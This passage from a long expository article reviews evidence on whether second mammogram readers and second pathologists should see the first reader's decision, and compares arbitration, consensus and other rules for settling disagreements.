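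The evidence that second readers copy the first decision is stronger. First readers in the blinded group made fewer recalls, and a higher proportion of those recalls turned out to be cancer. Such recalls should be easier to agree with, yet blinded second readers agreed with them less often than unblinded ones did, which is the opposite of what a difference in the quality of the first readers would have produced. It is also hard to think of a difference between centres that would change how second readers respond to a recall but not to a "no recall".

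The table of totals gives a rough idea of how much each factor contributed. The number of women whom both readers recalled was 4.6 per 1,000 lower with blinding. The gap would have been 3.0 per 1,000 if first readers had recalled as many women in the blinded group as in the unblinded one. About a third of the gap therefore arose at the first reading, because first readers recalled fewer women in the blinded group.

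Cooper and colleagues also separately analysed the 179,573 women screened at the six mixed centres, which used both blinded and unblinded readings. Blinding was also associated with lower odds of recall there (odds ratio 0.883, 95% credible interval 0.834 to 0.933). This is the best evidence that the lower recall rate doesn't just reflect the kind of centre that chooses blinding, since both groups of women came from the same areas and attended the same clinics.

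This comparison does not rule out every alternative explanation. Cautious or experienced first readers may choose the blind setting more often. The model allows for differences between second readers, but those first readers would recall fewer women whatever the second reader could see. A centre also counted as mixed if as few as 5% of its readings were of the less common kind, so some of the six may have used one of the settings for only a few readers or a few months. A trial that assigned blinding at random within centres would settle the question, and English software already has the switch needed to run one.

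### Why recall rose in one country and fell in the other

An invented example shows how the same influence can have opposite effects. A first reader recalls 400 of 10,000 women. A blinded second reader would also recall 250 of them, clear the other 150, and recall 160 women whom the first reader had cleared. One programme recalls a woman if either reader recommends it. Another sends disagreements to arbitration, which recalls one in five of the women referred to it.

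| Second reader | Recalls if either reader can recall | Recalls after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 560 | 312 |
| Unblinded, copies 20 of the first reader's recalls | 560 | 328 |
| Unblinded, copies 50 of the first reader's decisions not to recall | 510 | 302 |

If either reader can recall a woman, it makes no difference when the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall her. If arbiters settle disagreements, a copied recall brings her back without a review by the arbiters, who might have cleared her. Under both rules, copying a decision not to recall lowers the recall rate, but it also misses any cancer that only the second reader had noticed.

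The English figures look like the second row. Unblinded second readers agreed with more recalls, fewer cases went to arbitration, and the final recall rate was slightly higher. The Dutch figures look like the third row, with fewer recalls and lower sensitivity in the unblinded months.

A follow-up study described by Cooper and colleagues is evidence that the rule for disagreements matters, and that the contrast isn't simply between Dutch and English radiologists. A third Dutch radiologist reviewed the discordant readings and decided which women to recall. With this arbitration, the recall rate would have been 2.2% for blinded reading and 2.3% for unblinded. This reversed the original order, even though the programme and the first two readers were the same. The third radiologist made these decisions afterwards, with no woman waiting for an answer, so the exact rates might differ in practice.

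### Copying a decision not to recall

Results from the two countries still conflict on whether second readers copy a "no recall", which is more dangerous than copying a recall. In the Dutch programme, the first reader's recalls always stood. If first readers behaved the same way in blinded and unblinded months, the 4.4 extra recalls per 1,000 women in the blinded months can only have come from second readers recalling women whom the first had passed. Coolen's blinded second readers added 6.2 recalls per 1,000 in total, so losing 4.4 would remove most of the recalls a second reader adds.

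Dutch second readers seem to have copied recalls as well. The two readers disagreed on 57.2% of recalls in the blinded months and 29.1% in the unblinded months, so recalls by both readers were more common without blinding, even though total recalls fell.

In England, second readers alone recalled 16.1 women per 1,000 with blinding and 16.0 without. In a cohort this size, chance could mask a difference of about 0.5 per 1,000, or somewhat more after allowing for women sharing the same readers, but not a difference of 4.4. Either differences between centres masked a real effect in the English comparison, or second readers in the two programmes responded differently to a colleague's "no recall".

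Neither study tested why English and Dutch readers might respond differently, so any explanation is a guess. The most plausible one is that a recall by only one reader has different consequences in the two systems. An English second reader who disagrees with a "no recall" sends the woman's images to arbitration, where someone else makes the final decision, whereas a Dutch second reader who disagreed sent the woman straight to hospital. The Dutch reader therefore had more reason not to recall a woman for a faint finding when the first reader had seen nothing wrong.

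English readers also had a lower overall threshold for recall, so their disagreements may have involved different kinds of findings. Some unblinded English readers may also have ignored the first decision until they had made their own, or paid attention to it only when it was a recall. Most women are not recalled, so second readers expect to see "no recall", and it doesn't point them to any part of the image.

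First readers may also have contributed to the Dutch result. If they recalled fewer women when they knew that a colleague would see the decision, the recall rate would have fallen in the unblinded months without any copying. English first readers, however, recalled more women when the second reader could see their decisions. If Dutch first readers did the same, second readers must have reduced recalls by even more than the figures suggest.

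A programme deciding what to show its readers can most safely assume that a second reader can copy a "no recall" decision and that arbitration may discourage this. Arbitration can't correct a copied decision afterwards, because the two recorded decisions agree.

### The case for showing the first decision

One argument for unblinded reading is that it spares women unnecessary recalls. In the Dutch programme, for every 10,000 women, it led to 44 fewer recalls and about 24 fewer biopsies in women without cancer, but also six more interval cancers. Someone who gives a lot of weight to overdiagnosis and false alarms could reasonably accept that trade-off. But in the Dutch reanalysis, when arbitration was used, the recall rate was about the same whether the first decision was hidden or shown. The argument doesn't apply in England, where arbitration is routine and recalls were slightly higher without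 blinding.

Seeing the first decision might also save time, because a second reader who knows that the first saw nothing might get through a normal mammogram faster. Cooper and colleagues did not measure how readers worked, but the possible saving is limited. The European Commission's guideline panel puts the average time to read and report a digital mammogram at 33 to 48 seconds, so a full second reading of 1,000 women takes between 9 and 13 hours. If seeing the first decision made second readers a quarter faster, it would save two or three of those hours. That would help a service short of staff, but a reader who saves much more than that is probably not reading the images properly.

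Unblinded reading also reduces arbitration, because readers disagree less. In the English data, it led to two fewer arbitrations per 1,000 women but two more recalls. The panel notes that consensus, arbitration and recall assessments all take longer than a reading. On these numbers, it is doubtful that an English service saves any time overall by letting the second reader see the first decision. A recall also takes up a woman's day and usually worries her.

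A better argument is that the first reader may have noticed something that the second would overlook. The NHS Breast Screening Programme requires a reader who recommends further assessment to enter a reason that all the readers can see. A second reader who sees it can look again more closely at that part of the breast. This could catch a cancer that the first reader flagged but that the second would have passed and arbitration would then have dismissed.

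If this happened often, unblinded second readers should find more cancers. In England they recalled more women than blinded second readers did (51.8 against 47.3 per 1,000) but found no more cancers (8.3 against 8.4 per 1,000). Programme sensitivity was also the same to within a percentage point or two, so any benefit must be small. A programme that recalls every woman either reader flags can't gain this benefit, because the first reader's finding already leads to a recall.

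The Scottish agreement study suggests starting newly qualified readers as unblinded second readers so that they can learn from experienced colleagues. But it also found that less experienced second readers tend to agree with more experienced first readers, so a new reader in this role may learn a lot without being much of a check on the first reader.

Most of these benefits don't require the second reader to see the first decision before deciding. The software could hide it until the second reader has recorded a decision. A new reader would still find out what an experienced colleague thought, and would learn more by committing to an answer first. A second reader who had overlooked a marked finding could go back to it and add a comment for the arbiters. The recorded decision would have to stay unchanged, since otherwise the second reader could change it to match the first. English software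 doesn't currently enforce this.

The second reader inevitably knows the first decision when only the mammograms of women whom the first reader wants to recall are read again. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* (abnormal call rates, the Canadian term for recall rates) describes this as the most realistic option in Canada, given limited resources. It predicts that the recall rate will fall because the second reader will judge some of the findings harmless. That is probably right, but the English results suggest that a second reader who knows the first decision will approve some recalls that a blinded colleague would have questioned. This arrangement also loses the main benefit of double reading, because nobody rereads the mammograms of women whose cancers the first reader missed.

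### What the guidelines recommend

Cooper and colleagues cite the fourth edition of *European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2006) for the earlier European recommendation to blind the second reader. Many programmes still used film then, and blinding was difficult in practice. Coolen and colleagues explain that blinded double reading became technically feasible in the Netherlands only with digital mammography.

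The fourth edition also has a rule for the later stage, when a woman is having tests. Staff must not play down a suspicious image or tissue sample because a physical examination was normal, unless they have fully consulted the radiologist or pathologist. The same reasoning applies to screening, where one reader's "no recall" should not override a colleague's suspicion without discussion.

The European Commission's newer guideline, in a text dated October 2019, suggests double reading with consensus or arbitration over single reading. Its only suggestion about blinding is for research studies, to improve the evidence on double and single reading. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, published in 2023, still found no European recommendation on blinding.

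The panel set out to compare two readers with one, and it accepted studies of double reading whether or not the second reader was blinded. It never compared blinded with unblinded reading, so the Dutch study did not answer its question, and its silence is not a judgement that blinding makes no difference. The panel did remark that readings in one of its studies were independent without true blinding, and that this would tend to hide any difference between double and single reading. If second readers sometimes copy the first, studies of unblinded reading will underestimate what a second reader can contribute.

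Practice differs between countries. In the southern Dutch region covered by *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, blinded reading replaced unblinded reading in 2015, but Coolen's units in the same part of the country were already using it in 2013. In England, blinding remains optional, although some consider it the best method, according to the NHS Breast Screening Programme's guidance.

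The English guidance also cites the Dutch study as evidence that blinding increases sensitivity at the expense of specificity. That was true in the Dutch programme, which recalled every discordant case, but English services send such cases to arbitration. In Cooper's data from English services, sensitivity was the same with blinding and specificity was slightly higher (96.9% compared with 96.7%). An English service that turns on the blind option should expect to find about as many cancers as before, send a few more cases to arbitration and, if anything, recall slightly fewer women.

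## Whether the second pathologist should see the first diagnosis

A pathology trial randomised what the second reader saw, so it gives more direct evidence of anchoring than the two large mammography studies, neither of which randomised individual readings to be blinded or unblinded. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues reported the trial in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). Dermatopathologists are pathologists who specialise in skin, and melanocytic lesions are growths of pigment cells, from ordinary moles to melanoma.

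### The same slides a year apart

The researchers gave each of 149 dermatopathologists one of five sets of 18 skin biopsies. In the first phase, the participants diagnosed their set without knowing what other pathologists thought. At least 12 months later, they diagnosed the same biopsies again. They did not know the slides were repeats, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. The two phases produced 5,322 interpretations.

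Each diagnosis fell into one of five classes, which correspond to different treatments. Class I is a harmless or mildly abnormal mole, which needs no further treatment. Class II is a moderately abnormal mole. Class III includes severely abnormal moles and melanoma in situ, an early melanoma confined to the top layer of skin. Class IV is a thinner invasive melanoma, and Class V is a thicker one.

In the second phase, the participants saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random selection of their cases. Each was a real diagnosis of the same case, but the researchers always chose one that was more or less severe than the participant's own diagnosis from the first phase. For the remaining cases, they told the participant that no earlier diagnosis was available. The researchers needed these control cases because a pathologist who rereads a difficult slide after a year may change the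 diagnosis without any outside influence.

The trial reports its results as relative risks, which do not show how many diagnoses changed. Suppose pathologists reread 200 slides that they had previously put in class II. They reread 100 without seeing an earlier diagnosis and move 20 to a higher class. They reread the other 100 after seeing a more severe diagnosis and move 30 to a higher class. The relative risk of moving up is 30% ÷ 20%, or 1.5. The diagnosis they were shown accounts for about 10 of the 30 moves, since about 20 would have happened anyway. An increase from 2 moves to 3 would give the same relative risk.

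In the real trial, the relative risk of moving up after seeing a more severe diagnosis was 1.52 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and that of moving down after seeing a less severe one was 1.38 (1.19 to 1.59). In MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, Elmore said that a stronger pull upwards would fit with doctors' concern about missing something. But the two intervals overlap a good deal, so the pull may be equally strong in both directions. English mammogram readers, by contrast, seemed to copy decisions to recall but not decisions to clear.

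The results for diagnoses that were correct in the first phase are the most worrying. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was in the same class as the reference diagnosis from an expert panel. The other pathologist's diagnosis was always in a different class, so in these cases it was wrong, and anyone who moved towards it made an error. The relative risk of moving up was 1.96 (1.31 to 2.93) for initially correct diagnoses and 1.46 (1.27 to 1.68) for incorrect ones. The relative risk of moving down was 1.37 for initially correct diagnoses and 1.32 for incorrect ones.

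The trial shows that being right the first time did not reliably protect pathologists from being swayed. The 1.96 does not establish that they are easier to sway when they are right, because its interval includes the figure for incorrect diagnoses. Pathologists also probably change correct diagnoses less often when left alone, and with a lower starting rate, the same number of extra changes produces a larger ratio.

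Confidence in their own independence did not clearly protect the pathologists from influence either. Before the trial, 31% of the participants had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them. Their relative risk of moving up was 1.29, compared with 1.64 for those who said they were somewhat influenced, but the difference was not statistically significant. MDedge reports that their risk of moving down was nearly identical to that of the others. A department therefore can't rely on asking its pathologists whether they need blinding.

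The effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary practice. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) gives two reasons why the trial may have underestimated it. Some participants may have kept notes from the first phase, and people may be less easily influenced when they know they are being tested. But Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. Pathologists would presumably be harder to sway on an obvious melanoma, but they would also have less reason to ask for a second opinion.

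### Anchoring and overall accuracy

The trial does not show whether unblinded second opinions are less accurate overall. In ordinary practice, the second pathologist would often have made the same diagnosis as the first, but in the trial the earlier diagnosis always differed from the participant's own. The share of earlier diagnoses that were correct also depended on how the researchers selected them, not on how accurate first reports usually are. A fair comparison has to count the errors that pathologists avoid by seeing a correct first diagnosis, as well as the new errors they make after seeing a wrong one.

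In *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) made a comparison closer to ordinary practice. They used 100 skin biopsies, 20 from each class, and diagnoses by 225 dermatopathologists. In blinded readings, three pathologists diagnosed a case without seeing one another's opinions. In unblinded readings, the second pathologist saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both. The final diagnosis was the one that at least two pathologists gave, or the middle one if all three differed.

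| | One pathologist | Three, blinded | Three, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three in the same class | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three in different classes | – | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| All three in the same class, when the final diagnosis was wrong | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Blinded and unblinded second opinions each improved on a single pathologist by about four percentage points. The difference between them was less than one point, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that either could be two or three points better, which is a lot when the whole benefit is only about four. The comparison also wasn't randomised, because the blinded opinions came from an earlier study with different pathologists.

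Seeing the first diagnosis can strongly anchor the second pathologist without changing their accuracy. Suppose two pathologists each diagnose 65 of 100 slides correctly. Both are right on 50 slides, only the first is right on 15, and only the second is right on another 15. If the second pathologist adopts the first diagnosis on a third of the slides in each group of 15, they gain five correct diagnoses and lose five. They still get 65 right but disagree with the first pathologist less often.

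More generally, if the second pathologist adopts a fraction f of the diagnoses they would otherwise have disagreed with, whether these are right or wrong:

change in the second pathologist's accuracy = f × (first pathologist's accuracy − second pathologist's accuracy)

Anchoring therefore reduces accuracy the most when an expert reviews a less expert colleague. If the first pathologist is right on 60 slides and the expert on 80, an expert who adopts a quarter of the diagnoses they would have rejected will be right on only 75. Kerr's comparison could easily have missed this effect, because all its pathologists were experienced dermatopathologists. If departments follow the College of American Pathologists' advice and choose reviewers who are at least as expert as the first pathologist, anchoring will either lower the reviewer's accuracy or leave it unchanged, unless reviewers are more likely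 to adopt a correct first diagnosis than a wrong one.

Even where accuracy is the same, more of the remaining errors go unnoticed with unblinded review. Applying the percentages in the table to 1,000 cases gives about 308 wrong final diagnoses with blinding and 301 without. All three pathologists would agree on about 59 of the wrong diagnoses with blinding and 90 without, and a unanimous diagnosis gives nobody a reason to look again. The drawback of blinding is that the pathologists would disagree about roughly 100 more cases in every 1,000, most of which would have the right final diagnosis.

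One of the 100 cases was a thicker invasive melanoma (class V). Unblinded review produced 16 final diagnoses of it, and seven put it in class III or lower. In two of the seven, all three pathologists agreed on class III. A surgeon acting on that diagnosis would remove less skin around the tumour than the guidelines suggest for a class V melanoma, and would have no reason to order further tests that the patient may need.

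Agreement also made pathologists more confident. On a six-point scale, the third pathologist's confidence was 0.56 points higher when their diagnosis matched both earlier ones, a sizeable difference given that nearly 90% of the ratings were between 4 and 6. Some of this difference must reflect easy cases, on which people both agree and feel sure. But Kerr and colleagues report that confidence tended to rise with agreement even when the diagnosis was wrong. So when a reviewer has seen the earlier diagnosis and agrees with it, their confidence is poor evidence that it is right.

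### Simulated second opinions on breast biopsies

Most of the evidence about which biopsies to review comes from simulations. The largest one for breast biopsies is *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016). The researchers had 115 pathologists each classify 60 biopsies, from a collection of 240, as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer), DCIS or invasive cancer. They then compared these diagnoses with those of a panel of three experts.

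The researchers simulated second opinions by taking every possible ordered group of three pathologists who had diagnosed the same slide and treating them as the first, second and third reviewers. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis was final. Otherwise, the third pathologist decided. This produced more than five million simulated reviews, which the researchers used to test 12 strategies, such as reviewing every biopsy, reviewing only those that the first pathologist found difficult, or using only reviewers who saw many breast biopsies.

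With a single pathologist, 24.7% of diagnoses differed from the panel's, and a second opinion on every biopsy reduced this to 18.1%. Diagnoses that were too severe fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and those not severe enough from 14.8% to 12.1%. The rate of disagreement with the panel was lowest, at 14.3%, when every opinion came from a pathologist who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week.

Misclassification of atypia was much harder to correct. Pathologists working alone misclassified 52.2% of these cases, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy. When a second opinion was available for every biopsy, 56% of atypia cases needed a third pathologist because the first two disagreed, compared with 4% of invasive cancers.

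Each pathologist recorded a diagnosis before the researchers paired it with anyone else's, so the first diagnosis could not influence the second opinion. The fall from 24.7% to 18.1% is therefore an estimate of what blinded review can achieve, and a department whose reviewers see the first diagnosis can't assume it will get the same result. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on how the first interpretation influences later ones. The 2022 trial provided some of that research, but for skin rather than breast biopsies.

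The overall percentages are also higher than a department would see in ordinary work, because the researchers made atypia 30% of the test cases to have enough difficult ones to study. The rates within each category are therefore a better guide for a department than the overall percentages.

### Which biopsies gain most from a second opinion

*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar simulation for skin biopsies, with a less encouraging result. It used 240 biopsies and 187 pathologists (113 general pathologists and 74 dermatopathologists). These opinions were also blinded by design. The table shows the share of diagnoses that differed from the expert panel's.

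| Panel's diagnosis | One pathologist | Second opinion on every biopsy | Second opinion only if the first diagnosis is invasive melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | 7.8% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| Class II | 75.3% | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| Class III | 59.6% | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Class IV | 57.2% | 52.4% | 61.8% |
| Class V | 27.9% | 26.0% | 29.9% |
| All test cases | 47.9% | 44.8% | 48.5% |

Reviewing every biopsy halved the share of diagnoses that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were not severe enough stayed at about 42%. In classes II to IV, more than half of individual diagnoses differed from the panel's, so a second opinion from a similar pathologist was often no help. This is another case of shared error, which blinding can't remove.

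Some of the diagnoses counted as errors may not be the pathologists' mistakes. Piepkorn and colleagues point out that features such as the size and symmetry of a lesion vary continuously, and each pathologist has to decide how much abnormality is enough for a given class. When 187 pathologists differ from three experts mostly in one direction, the experts may simply be using a lower threshold for abnormality. A second opinion can't resolve a disagreement about where that threshold should be.

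The right-hand column shows a problem with reviewing only the most serious diagnoses. Nobody reviews an invasive melanoma that the first pathologist misses, and when the first pathologist does recognise one, two reviewers can still outvote the correct diagnosis. As a result, the strategy misclassified more invasive melanomas than a single pathologist did, although it reduced overdiagnosis.

Breast pathology has a milder version of the same problem. Laboratories with a review policy mostly require a second opinion for new diagnoses of invasive cancer, where single pathologists differed from the panel in only 3.9% of cases. Reviewing only these diagnoses lowered the overall error rate from 24.7% to 23.9%, which could have been chance. Departments still have good reasons to check a diagnosis that leads to major treatment, but one that wants to correct as many errors as possible should review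 other diagnoses first.

The best cases to start reviewing are those first diagnosed as atypia or DCIS. When the simulated reviewers checked these as well as invasive cancers, overdiagnosis of benign breast biopsies fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. The first pathologist's doubts can also help decide which cases to review. In the skin simulation, reviewing every case reduced the error rate to 44.8%. Reviewing only the 43% for which the first pathologist wanted a second opinion achieved most of that reduction, bringing the rate to 45.5%. But in the breast study, second opinions also corrected some diagnoses that the first pathologist had not doubted, which a policy based on doubt alone would miss.

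The reviewer's expertise mattered more than the choice of cases. General pathologists working alone misclassified 52.8% of the skin biopsies. The rate was 50.1% when other general pathologists reviewed the diagnoses and 40.7% when dermatopathologists did. A single dermatopathologist with no reviewer misclassified 40.5%, so sending these biopsies straight to a dermatopathologist would have been as accurate as having dermatopathologists review a general pathologist's diagnosis. Geijer and Geijer suspected the same about specialist radiologists.

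Two cost analyses suggest that selective review can pay for itself. In *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology*, Tosteson, Yang and colleagues (2017) estimated the effects of various national strategies in the United States over the 12 months after a breast biopsy. With a realistic mix of cases, 92.2% of diagnoses would match the reference diagnosis without second opinions, and 95.1% would if every biopsy had one. Reviewing only first diagnoses of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer would reduce overtreatment from 4.7% to 1.8% and lower the cost of care from $6.049 billion to $5.907 billion. It would also lead to less overtreatment than universal review, probably because a second opinion on a benign diagnosis can only change it to a more severe one.

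For skin biopsies, Healio's *Selective second opinions may lead to better accuracy, less cost* (2021) reports estimated accuracy of 83.2% with no second opinions, 86.5% with selective ones and 87.4% with universal ones. Universal second opinions would cost over $10 million more per 100,000 biopsies, or about $2,400 for each additional accurate diagnosis. Selective ones would save $1.9 million. Neither kind reduced the share of diagnoses that understated severity, which was 8.8% without second opinions and 9.1% with them.

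These savings are small relative to the total cost of care, and both analyses looked only one year ahead. A missed melanoma or breast cancer may cost far more after the first year, so a one-year analysis favours strategies that prevent overtreatment. The estimates also rest on the same kind of blinded readings as the simulations. If reviewers see the first diagnosis and accept some they would otherwise have rejected, a department will pay for the reviews but get less benefit than estimated.

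### Clinical history and the first diagnosis

Most pathologists nevertheless want to see the first diagnosis. In Kerr's study, 85% of the 151 dermatopathologists who gave the unblinded opinions said they preferred to receive it. Asked when they would usually read it, 77% said after looking at the slides but before finalising their own diagnosis, 11% said before looking at the slides, and 11% said after finalising their diagnosis. Habits seem to differ for breast biopsies, since about half of the pathologists in an earlier survey said they usually hide their own diagnosis when they ask a colleague for a second opinion.

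The argument for letting the second pathologist see the first diagnosis is reasonable. Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told MDedge that a first report sometimes contains critical information, and that pathologists should decide case by case whether to read it. Kerr and colleagues note that a blinded reviewer can't consider the first pathologist's observations, which might be useful.

A pathology report usually contains both the patient's clinical history and the first diagnosis. The history includes facts that the slide doesn't show, such as the patient's age, the site of the lesion and any earlier treatment. The first diagnosis is a colleague's judgement of the same slide. For example, a mole that grows back after a partial removal can look like melanoma under the microscope. A reviewer who doesn't know about the earlier removal may diagnose cancer in a harmless lesion, and studying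 the slide more carefully may not prevent the mistake. The reviewer needs to know about the removal, but not what the first pathologist diagnosed.

The trial varied only whether participants saw the first diagnosis, so it gives no reason to withhold the patient's history. If anything, the participants in these skin studies had too little history. In Kerr's comparison, they knew only the patient's age and sex, the site of the biopsy and the type of specimen. With a full history, they might have been more accurate and less dependent on a colleague's opinion.

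Some information is harder to classify as evidence or opinion. A dermatologist's note that a mole "looks like melanoma" is an opinion, but it belongs with the history because it comes from examining the patient's skin and adds evidence that the slide lacks. Special stains are also evidence, and the reviewer should have the stained slides without the first pathologist's interpretation. The choice of stains may still reveal what the first pathologist suspected.

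The rule for selecting cases can also give away the first diagnosis. If a department reviews only first diagnoses of atypia, DCIS and invasive cancer, every reviewer knows that the first pathologist didn't consider the biopsy benign, so hiding the report only partly blinds them. The department could weaken this clue by adding some biopsies with a benign first diagnosis, which might also catch cancers the first pathologist missed.

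### History first, diagnosis last

Kerr and colleagues suggest that the second pathologist review the case blinded and then discuss it with the first if they disagree. Elmore likewise recommends examining the slides "at least initially" without the first report. A department could do this by releasing the information in stages.

| Stage | What the second pathologist receives | What they record |
|---|---|---|
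| 1 | Clinical history, all slides and stains, and how the laboratory prepared the tissue | A diagnosis, with any doubts or requests for more tests |
| 2 | The first pathologist's diagnosis, description and reasons | Whether they agree, and any feature they had overlooked |
| 3 | A discussion with the first pathologist, if they disagree | The final diagnosis and the reason for any change |

As with mammograms, the stage 1 diagnosis has to stay unchanged, even when the second pathologist is right to change their mind at stage 2. The first pathologist may, for instance, have noticed a small group of invasive cells at the edge of one slide.

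Kerr and colleagues proposed a blinded review followed by discussion but did not test it, so its effect on accuracy is uncertain. Blinding should prevent anchoring at stage 1, but anchoring could return at stages 2 and 3, particularly if the first pathologist is more senior.

Most reviewers should have little extra work. The 77% who already look at the slides first would only have to write down their own conclusion before reading the first diagnosis. Someone else would have to separate the history from the diagnosis, which is easier if the department's request form has a section for each.

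A hospital that reviews slides for a patient referred to it for melanoma treatment may be unable to blind its pathologist completely, because the referral reveals the diagnosis. But it can withhold the first pathologist's measurement of the tumour's thickness until its own pathologist has made one. Thickness helps to distinguish class IV from class V, and so to decide whether the patient needs further tests.

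## How to settle disagreements between readers

A programme that blinds its readers to each other's decisions has more disagreements to settle. In the Dutch programme, the rule for settling them affected sensitivity as much as blinding did.

The terms "arbitration" and "consensus" don't reliably show how a programme settles disagreements. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, define arbitration as a decision by a single third reader and consensus as a decision by a group. But the 26 studies they reviewed often use the words interchangeably, and some describe "arbitration by a panel". In a few, "consensus" only means that the programme recalls a woman if both readers flagged her, without any discussion. It is safer to ask who makes the final decision and whether the original readers take part.

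### The rules applied to 300 disagreements

Suppose two blinded readers disagree about whether to recall each of 300 women, of whom 20 have cancer and 280 don't.

A programme can settle disagreements without a further reading by using one of two rules. If it recalls every woman flagged by either reader, it recalls all 300 women on whom the readers disagreed, finds all 20 cancers among them and causes 280 false alarms. If it recalls only women flagged by both readers, it recalls none of the 300 and misses all 20 cancers.

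Under the other rules, the result depends on how well people judge the case when they look again. Suppose a third reader would recall 70% of the women with cancer and 20% of those without. If this reader has the final say, the programme finds 14 cancers and causes 56 false alarms. A majority vote among the three readers gives the same result, because the first two votes cancel out. In pathology, a third opinion may not settle the disagreement, because three pathologists can give three different diagnoses, as sometimes happened in Kerr's skin biopsy comparison.

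A panel of three equally good readers could decide by majority vote, or recall a woman if any member wants to. The two original readers could also discuss the case. If the reader who is right persuades the other in three out of four cases, they find 15 cancers and cause 70 false alarms. But if the senior reader always prevails, and had wanted to recall half the women with cancer and half of those without, the pair would do no better than tossing a coin.

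| Rule | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader is positive | 20 | 0 | 280 |
| Recall only if both are positive | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Original readers discuss, and the right one usually persuades the other | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| Original readers discuss, and the senior one always prevails | 10 | 10 | 140 |
| Third reader decides | 14 | 6 | 56 |
| Two of three readers | 14 | 6 | 56 |
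| New panel of three, majority vote | 15.7 | 4.3 | 29 |
| New panel of three, any member can recall | 19.5 | 0.5 | 137 |

The panel figures are averages, calculated as if the members' errors were unrelated. That is unlikely for cases on which two readers have already disagreed. If the three members always agreed, the panel would do no better than a single third reader, so a real panel's performance would probably fall between that of a single third reader and the panel figures.

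According to Public Health England's *NHS Breast Screening Programme Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), an arbitrator can reduce recalls but can't increase sensitivity. This is true if the alternative is to recall every woman whom either reader flags, because the arbitrator never sees a cancer that both readers passed. But two readers who settle their disagreements can find more cancers and cause fewer false alarms than one reader alone. Among the 54,808 Danish women studied by von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues, the first reader found cancer in 0.68% and caused false alarms in 2.85%. After consensus, the share of cancers found rose to 0.78% and the share of false alarms fell to 2.35%.

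### Third readers in the Dutch programme

In the Dutch arbitration study, which Hackney and colleagues summarise, a third radiologist judged the disagreements from 84,927 screens without knowing the outcomes. The programme had recalled every woman whose readings disagreed, so hospital tests had already shown who had cancer. Discordant readings made up 57.2% of recalls when the second reading was blinded and 29.1% when it was not, so blinding left the third radiologist far more to decide.

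Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, used the same screens but arbitrated only the low-suspicion disagreements. In these cases, only one radiologist wanted a recall, and that radiologist graded the finding BI-RADS 0 (needs further investigation).

| | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Programme sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
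|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded** | | | | |
| Recall every disagreement | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Arbitrate low-suspicion ones only | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% | 26.3% |
| Arbitrate all | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| **Unblinded** | | | | |
| Recall every disagreement | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Arbitrate low-suspicion ones only | 2.5% | 6.5 | 74.6% | – |
| Arbitrate all | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% | 27.5% |

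With blinding, arbitrating every disagreement would have cut recalls by about a third, but with a statistically significant fall in sensitivity (p = 0.013). Based on the published rates, arbitration would have avoided about 475 false alarms and missed about 28 cancers, or 17 false alarms avoided per cancer missed. Without blinding, it would have avoided about 216 false alarms and missed about 12 cancers, or 18 per cancer missed. Sensitivity fell less without blinding mainly because there were fewer disagreements to arbitrate.

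These sensitivity figures may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers counted as an interval cancer every cancer that the third radiologist dismissed. If half of the 28 had gone unnoticed until the next screen, sensitivity with blinding would have been about 79%, though the women concerned would have been no better off.

The table also supports blinding readers even if arbitration follows. Blinded reading with full arbitration had the same sensitivity as unblinded reading without arbitration (76.0%), but with about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women instead of 22. The two groups of women attended in different months, so the match in sensitivity is partly luck. When a second reader copies the first, a disagreement disappears without anyone examining it properly. Arbitration removes disagreements only after another radiologist has looked at the images, and it seems to be better at removing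 those over harmless findings.

Arbitrating only the low-suspicion disagreements was a better trade-off. With blinding, it would have avoided about 240 false alarms and missed about eight cancers, or 30 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. This decrease in cancer detection was too small to reach statistical significance in a study of this size. Klompenhouwer and colleagues recommend the approach and report that it would not have decreased detection.

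If the third radiologists made the same decisions in both analyses, also arbitrating the more suspicious findings would have avoided only about 12 more false alarms for each additional cancer missed. A colleague's doubts are a weaker reason to dismiss a case when one radiologist strongly suspects cancer.

### The mammographer's opinion

A third radiologist's time is expensive, so Coolen, Lameijer and colleagues (2018) examined whether the note written by the mammographer (the technologist) could settle disagreements instead, in *Incorporation of the technologist's opinion for arbitration of discrepant assessments among radiologists*. In their Dutch series, the two blinded radiologists had disagreed about 998 of the women who were recalled, and 100 of these 998 had cancer.

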